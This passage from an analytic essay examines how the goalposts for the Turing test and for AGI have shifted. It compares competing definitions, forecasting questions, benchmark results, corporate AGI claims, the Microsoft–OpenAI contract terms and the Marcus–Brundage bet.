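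Whether a changed criterion is a correction depends partly on whether the machine that met the old one has the abilities people expected of it. Goostman met the 30% criterion but couldn't say how many marbles were in a bowl, so rejecting its pass as evidence of intelligence was clearly a correction. LLMs can do much more. Béchard mentions that GPT-4 scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam, and similar models also translate, write software and answer questions on almost any subject, so what Davis said of Deep Blue doesn't apply to them.

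Yet a win rate is a poor measure of those abilities because it depends so heavily on the persona prompt. Critics are right about that, but it doesn't show that the models have no intelligence.

Some critics did commit to new criteria. In a 2014 article that Kurzweil quotes, Gary Marcus proposed a program that could watch any television programme or online video and answer questions about it, such as why a character had considered ordering a killing. The organisers of the 2015 meeting planned a championship of three to five tasks, with honours for the first program to reach human level in each. Scientific American later described a $25,000 prize for the Winograd challenge and suggestions for other events, including school science exams and a construction task requiring perception and physical action.

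These commitments are valuable because people can hold the critics to them. Programs have beaten the Winograd schemas, and models such as Google's Gemini can answer questions about videos. Marcus wrote in 2025 that passing the Turing test "hardly matters", which is consistent with what he said in 2014. But if a model can answer questions about any video as well as a teenager, he should either accept that it has met his criterion or explain what was wrong with it.

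#### Winograd schemas

The timing is slightly less clear than it looks, because Hofstadter's email appeared in print only in 2022, in a paper whose conclusion it supports. But other people raised similar doubts at a conference in 2012 and a workshop in 2015, and Kocijan and colleagues were criticising a test that some of them had helped to create. Hofstadter's reason also didn't depend on any result. He wrote that pronouns were one type of example "among thousands", so a program could master them and still understand very little.

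The new criterion is the weak point. Researchers have suggested asking programs to explain their answers, which would make the test harder to write and mark. Davis also keeps a collection of commonsense tests, which contained 157 when the paper appeared. With so many to choose from, a critic could nearly always find one that machines had not yet passed. To commit fairly, the critic would name a few of the tests and a passing score in advance.

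### Claimants change criteria too

People who announce a pass have often chosen an easier criterion than the original. Temtsin and colleagues complain that later testers used benchmarks Turing never specified, as the University of Reading did when it declared that Goostman had passed. The Skeptic's *The Turing test is no longer fit for purpose* (2026) adds that using a single partner weakens the test.

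Simon did something similar with chess. When he made his forecast in 1957, he expected a champion program to search selectively, as a grandmaster does, and he helped design a program that searched this way. In 1996 he admitted that he hadn't foreseen how much brute force would contribute. He still counted Deep Blue as a thinker because it combined brute force with some ability to discard useless moves. He may have been right, but Deep Blue was a different kind of machine from the one he had predicted.

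Some claims of success on pronoun tests also rest on looser rules. To get enough examples, researchers paid members of the public to write WinoGrande, a large collection of schemas. Kocijan and colleagues say that these schemas often fall far short of Levesque's guidelines. A high score on such a collection is weaker evidence than the same score on carefully written schemas.

Claimants who publish their criterion before they have any results, as Segersven and Henttonen did for the Finnish test of ChatGPT 5.2, can't choose it to fit the outcome, though they can still choose a lenient one. Jones and Bergen made their own test harder over time, moving from two-party to three-party games and then tripling the time limit.

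### Should researchers retire the test?

The 75th anniversary of Turing's paper, in October 2025, prompted several calls to abandon the test. *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test*, in Communications of the ACM, reports on a meeting at the Royal Society in London where speakers agreed the test had become an unhelpful distraction. The computer scientist Wendy Hall said Turing had overestimated human intelligence, because people are very easy to fool. Alan Kay, a pioneer of personal computing, suggested that scientific papers should have a half-life, and that the one for Turing's should be short. In the title of a Nature article that month, Elizabeth Gibney wrote that language models had "killed the Turing test" and asked whether anyone needed a replacement.

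Ball's *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?* describes the London speakers as fairly unanimous that the test was meaningless from the start. If that is their view, they aren't moving the goalposts. ELIZA easily impressed its users in the 1960s, which gives the speakers a reason for their view that predates the recent results and doesn't depend on them. But gullibility alone can't explain those results, because the judges who mistook GPT-4.5 for a human usually recognised ELIZA as a machine.

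Another argument from the meeting fits the AI effect more closely. Sarah Dillon, a professor at Cambridge, said that LLMs make the test irrelevant because they are "just sequence prediction machines". McDermott's reply to the critics of Deep Blue applies here, since any mechanism will sound unimpressive when someone describes a single step of it. Dillon's other argument, that a pass proves only that a machine can imitate some of the intellectual operations of a human, is better because it would hold for any mechanism.

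At a conference in Cambridge that October, James Manyika of Google said, "We've passed the Turing test, now what?", according to King's E-Lab's *Imitation and Intelligence*. The consensus on the second day was milder than in London. King's E-Lab's *From Imitation to Insight* sums it up as the view that the test is not dead but has become "a limiting metaphor".

The most detailed proposal for a replacement appeared in the journal Science in August 2026, as *The next Turing tests*. Hernández-Orallo wrote it with six co-authors, including Umang Bhatt of Cambridge. As CHIA explains, they want to stop asking whether a machine can imitate, match or replace a human, and to evaluate AI from three standpoints instead:

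- "Diversity" concerns whether a system has the right mix of strengths and weaknesses for a particular role, since AI progress is not a single ladder leading up to human level.
- "Partnership" concerns whether working with AI makes people more capable over time, or leads them to rely on it too much and lose skills.
- "Systemicity" concerns the wider and longer-term effects on different communities, beyond the benefit to one user.

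These are worth knowing about a product or a policy, but they have no pass mark, so they can't settle whether machines have reached a given level of intelligence. The proposal measures something different, which is legitimate as long as nobody presents it as a stricter version of the old test. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, stays closer to Turing's format in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), but would test whether a machine can do useful work instead of whether it can fool a judge.

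Gonçalves defends the test by arguing that most criticism is aimed at Weizenbaum's version of it. Turing wanted to know whether a machine could learn to imitate human intelligence, whereas Weizenbaum showed that people attribute intelligence to a very simple program. Gonçalves also thinks the success of LLMs has taught researchers that a machine can master language from patterns of use instead of hand-written rules. He asks who, before then, would have said that learning and using language required no intelligence. Block came close to saying so in 1981, but his imaginary machine only looked up stored replies and learned nothing, so Gonçalves has a point. His defence is harder to square with his own rule that a machine doesn't qualify if its makers engineered it specifically to pass. Nobody built GPT-4.5 for the imitation game, but it needed a persona prompt written for that purpose to win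 most of its games.

Some researchers would rather extend the test than retire it. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) keeps Turing's idea of indistinguishability but applies it to any pair of agents, so the imitated agent need not be human. This avoids the old complaint that the test rewards human habits of speech. It also means the result shows how two systems compare with each other, but not how close either is to a person.

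Temtsin and colleagues want to keep the original test. They argue that nobody can legitimately dismiss it until researchers have run it as Turing intended, and that GPT-4-Turbo's failure in their own experiment makes the recent calls to abandon it questionable. This answers people who think the test is too easy, but not Hayes and Ford, who objected that imitating a human is the wrong goal, an objection that would apply equally if every machine failed.

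Their argument from the test's practical use is stronger. Fraudsters and political campaigns could use a chatbot that passes for human, and Temtsin and colleagues say there are no mature methods for measuring how well chatbots deceive people. An imitation game could serve as a warning. It would measure the danger almost directly, because the ability to pass for human in conversation is what worries the tester.

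## Why is the threshold for AGI disputed in the same way?

Forecasters predicting when AGI will arrive need an event they can check, and many have chosen a Turing test. *AGI When?*, the market behind the AI clock on the prediction site Manifold, will resolve to the year an AI can pass "a high quality, adversarial Turing test". In an adversarial test, the judges do their best to expose the machine, and the human foils do their best to prove they are human. The market's description offers the rules of Kurzweil's bet with Kapor as one model for the test.

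One trader said that nobody would train an AI to lie as well as such a test requires. If so, the market could stay open long after machines had overtaken people at everything else. Any forecast of this kind also depends on what counts as a pass, which people have long disputed.

### Metaculus's "weakly general" AI

The best-known question of this sort is on the forecasting site Metaculus. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked when a single system would be able to do four things that a typical college-educated person can do easily:

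- reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as WinoGrande
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admissions exam, working from images of the pages and having trained on fewer than ten SAT exams
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

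The system must also be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe its progress in the game. This stops a developer from qualifying by bundling four separate programs together. The question resolves if someone demonstrates such a system, if its developers make a credible statement that it meets the criteria, or if a committee of the question's author and two AI experts votes that it does.

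In December 2024, forecasters on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* gave a median date of 11 December 2026. By October 2025 the question was still open and the median had slipped by about ten months, to 17 October 2027, although AI had improved a great deal in between.

The criteria may explain some of this. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which somebody is trying to make the machine fail. The Loebner contest has also ended, so no regular event could settle whether a machine passes. An LLM trained on much of the web could solve every SAT problem and still fail the SAT condition, because it has probably read more than ten SAT exams.

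Metaculus also has a stricter question, about the first "general" AI system rather than the first "weakly general" one. It requires a two-hour adversarial Turing test with images and audio, and a robot that can assemble a model car. In October 2025 its median forecast was June 2033, nearly six years later than the median for the weaker question. Forecasters on the same site, with the same information about AI, therefore gave very different dates for general AI depending on which tasks the system had to complete. Another group expected AGI about 1.3 years after a machine passes the silver-medal test, according to Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). Only 41 people answered that question, but they evidently saw passing the test as a sign that AGI was near rather than as AGI itself.

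### Definitions in use

In an email that Marcus (2024) published, Kurzweil, who expects AGI by 2029, defines it as AI that can perform "any cognitive task an educated human can". This could mean matching one educated person at everything that person can do, or matching every educated person at their own speciality, which no human has ever done.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition leaves open whether physical work counts, and whether "most" refers to the number of tasks or to the wages people earn from them.

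In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale instead of a single threshold. Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* that they compare AI with people skilled at a task because employers hire specialists, not randomly selected humans. "Competent AGI" must do at least as well as the median skilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including planning and self-evaluation. "Expert AGI" must reach the 90th percentile, and superintelligence must beat everyone. "Emerging AGI" ranks below these levels and covers systems that roughly match an unskilled person. The 2025 update of the DeepMind paper still placed AI at the emerging level.

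*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) went furthest in attaching numbers to the term. It defines AGI as AI that matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It tests for ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points, and an AI that scores 100% counts as AGI. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of data on human intelligence tests.

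| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The totals depend on weighting all ten abilities equally. If knowledge, literacy and mathematics counted for 20 points each and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40, GPT-5 would score 74%. If an AI's general intelligence were only as good as its weakest ability, GPT-5 would score zero, because it can't store new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves compare a mind to an engine held back by its worst component, which fits scoring by the weakest ability better than adding up the scores. Reynolds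 (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, makes a similar objection, asking whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent. *A Definition of AGI* concedes that the total can mislead and recommends publishing the whole profile.

A score of 100% is also a higher standard than the wording suggests. It requires mastering everything on the list, and many well-educated adults would fall short on at least one item.

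Two founders of DeepMind set the threshold for AGI at very different levels. Shane Legg uses "minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. In November 2026 he gave it a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Demis Hassabis requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) reports his proposal to train an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

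An advantage of Hassabis's test is that the AI can't have read the answer. But almost every human would fail it, so it tests for a rare kind of genius rather than for general intelligence. A failure would also be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train a modern model, so the AI might fail only because it had too little to learn from.

| Definition | Do today's systems count as AGI? |
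|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Not yet, since he expects AGI by 2029 |
| OpenAI's charter | No if physical work counts, arguable if it doesn't |
| DeepMind's levels | "Emerging" yes, "competent" no as of the 2025 update |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No, because of long-term memory |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Not yet, by his own estimate |
| Hassabis's 1911 test | No |

Some of these answers may be out of date. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and newer models would do better on several of the ten abilities. But the memory problem seems to remain. The consultancy Forrester thinks AGI is here, yet its September 2026 article *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* concedes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra loses what it learns in a session when the session ends. A model that gets no points for long-term memory can't score above 90%.

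### Gradual progress and uneven progress

People would disagree about the date of AGI even if it consisted of a single ability, because abilities improve gradually. DeepMind's boundary for competence is the 50th percentile, but a system at the 49th is practically as good as one at the 51st. Words like "tall" and "bald" are vague in the same way. This vagueness causes only brief disagreement when progress is fast. If an AI's score rises by ten points a year, someone who sets the threshold at 80 and someone who sets it at 90 will disagree for one year.

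A more serious problem is that AGI covers many abilities, and machines acquire them at different times. Suppose everyone agrees that AI reaches human level in mathematics in 2025, in interpreting images in 2028 and in long-term memory in 2035. Someone who requires two of the three will say that AGI arrived in 2028, and someone who requires all three will say 2035. From 2028 until 2035 they will disagree about whether AGI exists, and no further test could settle the dispute because they already agree about every measurement.

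If AI progresses along a gradual scale, choosing a number as the cutoff settles where AGI begins. But AI progresses unevenly across abilities, so a definition also needs a list of abilities and a rule for combining them. The definitions above differ mostly in that list and rule. The Turing test has similar problems. Its testers disagree about whether a 35% win rate is enough and whether charm and slang can make up for weak arithmetic.

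### Right once or right every time

Reliability is one of the abilities that lag behind. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows several coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions form 136 families, each with four versions that differ only in details such as names or layout.

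Kelly and colleagues asked each model every question six times and scored the answers in two main ways. Single-try accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. The consistency score is much stricter: the probability that a model answers all four versions of a question correctly four times out of four, or 16 correct answers out of 16.

One mistake is enough to create a large gap between the two scores. If a model answers 23 of the 24 questions in a family correctly, its single-try accuracy is 95.8%. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six answers for the version with the mistake, and only five of them exclude the mistake, so the model's consistency score for the family is 5/15, or 33%.

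These are the five best of the 18 models.

| Model | Single try | Consistently right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |

Suppose a definition of AGI requires 95% on simple tasks. All five models pass if one try is enough. If they have to be right every time, they average 85.8% and all five fail. The margins of error leave some doubt about Gemini 4 Carbon's pass and GPT-6.2 Astra's failure, but not about the general result. Both measures are reasonable, because an occasional mistake is acceptable to someone who reads every answer before using it, but not to a company that wants to automate a task without supervision.

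Small differences in single-try accuracy also become large differences in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single-try accuracy but by 29.4 points on consistency.

Comparing the models with people doesn't give a clear answer either. Kelly and colleagues had four people attempt the original version of each question, and the average person got 90.8% right. A 95% threshold would exclude the average person, while all five models would meet it on one try. If anything, the comparison favours people, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong and at least three of the four people had got right. But they didn't ask anyone the same question repeatedly, so nobody knows how consistent people would be.

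The models and the people also struggled with different kinds of questions. Across all the questions considered, people did best on images (84%) and worst on mathematics and following rules (76%). The models showed the reverse order in the final set, scoring 98% on mathematics and 83% on images. On the consistency measure, four of the five best models exceeded 95% in mathematics, but none did on images. Whether AI has reached the human level at easy tasks therefore depends on which tasks are meant and how often it must succeed.

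### The *Nature* comment and its critics

In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters saw only a 1% chance that a major AI laboratory would claim that year to have developed AGI. In February 2026, four academics at the University of California San Diego claimed that laboratories had developed it, in the *Nature* comment that also declared Turing's question answered. They were the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen (not the Bergen who co-wrote the three-party study) and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy.

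They started with a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". The word "almost" allows a system to fail at some things that people find easy, whereas Kurzweil's "any" doesn't. As Johnson explains in the university's account, they sorted the evidence into three tiers. The "Turing-test level" consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level includes gold medals at olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The superhuman level requires revolutionary discoveries. They argued that LLMs had reached the first two, and that demanding the third would be unfair because hardly any human meets it.

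Like Turing, Chen and his co-authors argued that people should judge machines as they judge each other, by behaviour alone. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they accepted that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary", but thought clear cases don't need one. For example, humans clearly have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't.

Pointing to clear cases, such as a person and a calculator, addresses the worry about a gradual scale better than the worry about uneven abilities. A person is a clear case because people who can solve olympiad problems can also count mugs and remember last week. An LLM is unlike both the person and the calculator, so these cases are little help in classifying it.

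Tim Maudlin was one of several philosophers who raised objections in the discussion at Daily Nous. He returned to the look-up table, which Block had used against the Turing test, and denied that it is a bias to consider how a machine produces its answers. He wrote that a shopper can recognise real fruit at a glance, but not after learning that many people have been making imitations. This is a good reason for caution, though it doesn't show that LLMs are imitations in the relevant sense.

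Daniel Story found an inconsistency in the comment, which defines AGI by what humans can do but calls it an anthropocentric bias to require the abilities that depend on a body. If human abilities set the standard, there must be some other reason to leave those out. One possible reason is that moving one's limbs isn't a cognitive task, and Hendrycks and colleagues exclude it on that ground.

The comment's treatment of autonomy shows how much the choice of definition matters. It grants that LLMs don't set their own goals, but compares them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked and could still count as intelligent. That may be right about intelligence, but it can't establish AGI in OpenAI's sense, because OpenAI's charter requires systems to be "highly autonomous". *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly criticizes the comment for moving from "general intelligence" to "Artificial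 General Intelligence" as if they were the same.

In *AI and the human mind*, one of the replies *Nature* published, Vannacci (2026) rejected the comparison of the human mind and LLMs as two black boxes. He argued that nobody fully understands how the human mind works, but engineers know that LLMs predict the next piece of text, and this is enough to explain their behaviour without assuming intelligence. McDermott told critics of Deep Blue that any real explanation of intelligence ends in unintelligent steps, and the same reply applies here. Knowing that a model predicts text also doesn't explain how it solves a particular problem. Leon Bergen told Johnson that nobody has a detailed account of how these abilities emerged.

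Gary Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro objected that success on benchmarks, which developers can often game, isn't the real-world flexibility that people originally meant by AGI (Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*). Their *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* extends this objection even to correct solutions of open mathematical problems. They have a point about breadth, because a model can be brilliant at mathematics and unreliable with pictures. Gaming is a weaker explanation for the mathematics, since nobody can train a model on the answer to a problem that no one has solved. AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, and Kelly and colleagues mention a version of the generalised hypothesis in the proof checker Lean. This looks like the comment's superhuman tier, which the comment treated as too much to require.

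### "AGI has arrived"

After OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). It was his second such announcement of the year. TechSpot's headline, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, refers to his commercial interest, since developers train models like Astra on Nvidia's chips. Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", and without a definition the claim could not be checked.

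Forrester had published a definition of AGI in August 2025. It expected AGI to arrive in four stages, with the first, "competent" AGI, coming between 2026 and 2030. A competent AGI carries out related tasks over several days, identifies gaps in its knowledge and improves by criticising its own work. Forrester judged that Astra had just reached this stage.

Publishing the criteria a year in advance makes this a better claim than Huang's. But the first stage requires a system to be effective only "within a specific domain under close supervision". Many of the people who coined the term AGI would not apply it to such a system, because they wanted to distinguish general systems from ones that work in a single domain.

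Forrester's main evidence was ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games on which earlier frontier models had scored only about 1%. Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' harness, the software that connects a model to a task. The same model scored 99.9% with a harness from OpenAI that improved its memory. As with the persona prompt in the Turing test, the result depends on how much outside help a tester counts as part of the machine.

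Forrester also accused Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped to write *A Definition of AGI*, but answered Huang by pointing to ten harder tasks from a bet. He had published those tasks in December 2024, ten months before the paper's scored definition, so he did not invent a new standard after Astra's success. Still, it would help if he said which of the two criteria he would accept.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan think the threshold matters much less than either side assumes. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, little may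 change in most workplaces on the day a model meets some definition of AGI.

### A contract that depended on the word

The definition of AGI had financial consequences for OpenAI and its largest early investor, Microsoft. Under their original agreement, OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before that point. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute that claim.

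The companies reportedly also agreed on a financial criterion for AGI, which is the ability to generate $100 billion in profit. This is much easier to verify than "most economically valuable work", but it measures commercial success rather than capability. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. A very capable AI could also miss the target if competitors forced prices down.

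In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms, under which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models made after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel confirmed AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI.

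The panel was a sensible answer to the conflict of interest, but the announcement included no public definition of AGI for the panel to apply. The revision also gave some of the rights fixed end dates, which limited the damage a disputed verdict could do.

Microsoft and OpenAI changed their arrangement again in April 2026, leaving both companies freer to find other partners, according to Dellinger (2026) in *Microsoft's AI Chief Insists He's Not Posting Thirst Traps on Main*. In July, Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, reported a further revision that ended Microsoft's exclusive access to OpenAI's models and products. Some of the 2025 provisions may therefore no longer apply.

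### The Marcus and Brundage bet

Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, tried to fix the terms of the argument in advance. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027:

1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow the plot, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions.
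2. Read new novels and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, of *New York Times* quality, without obvious hallucinations.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language or by talking with a non-expert.
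7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same condition.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same condition.
10. Convert arbitrary mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

If AI manages eight, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At these odds, the bet is fair for Brundage only if he thinks he has at least a 91% chance of winning (20,000 divided by 22,000). We can infer little about Marcus's own estimate from the odds, because he would gain on average if Brundage's chance were any lower. Both men have promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the result determines only who chooses the charity.

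The bet is decided by a panel of judges that both men must accept and that has broad discretion. The judges can count a task that nobody has attempted if they conclude that AI could have done it with roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. This prevents Marcus from winning merely because no company expected to profit from a task such as writing obituaries. Some tailoring to each task is allowed, but using ten completely separate systems is not.

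After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the last task, the two men limited it to proofs that rely on results already in formal libraries or close to them. They also set the standard at 20 successes out of 20 papers from different areas.

The bet is open until the end of 2027. Two of the tasks look well within reach. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are good evidence that AI can handle the video game task, although that benchmark uses its own small games instead of commercial ones. The machine-checked proofs of 2026 are good evidence that AI can convert proofs, though success on a few famous theorems doesn't show that it would succeed on 20 out of 20.

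Brundage wins only if AI manages at least eight of the ten tasks. Even if it manages the first six, he needs two of the last four, which Marcus and Brundage describe as pushing the limits of the most proficient humans. If the judges accept the conversion of proofs as one of those two, he still needs a prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery. AI's mathematical results are his best candidate for a discovery, but the judges would have to treat mathematics as a science and agree that people had little part in the work.

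The wording of the easier tasks could matter just as much. Legal briefs must contain no invented cases, and the code must be "reliably" free of bugs. An AI that succeeds nineteen times out of twenty might pass or fail, depending on whether the judges look at its typical attempt or its worst, as in *Humanity's First Exam*.

Marcus and Brundage agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence, so Marcus could not easily dismiss that result afterwards. A win for Marcus would show much less, because almost nobody can do some of the tasks, such as writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay or making a Nobel-calibre discovery. An AI could match an educated adult at everything and still fall short of eight.
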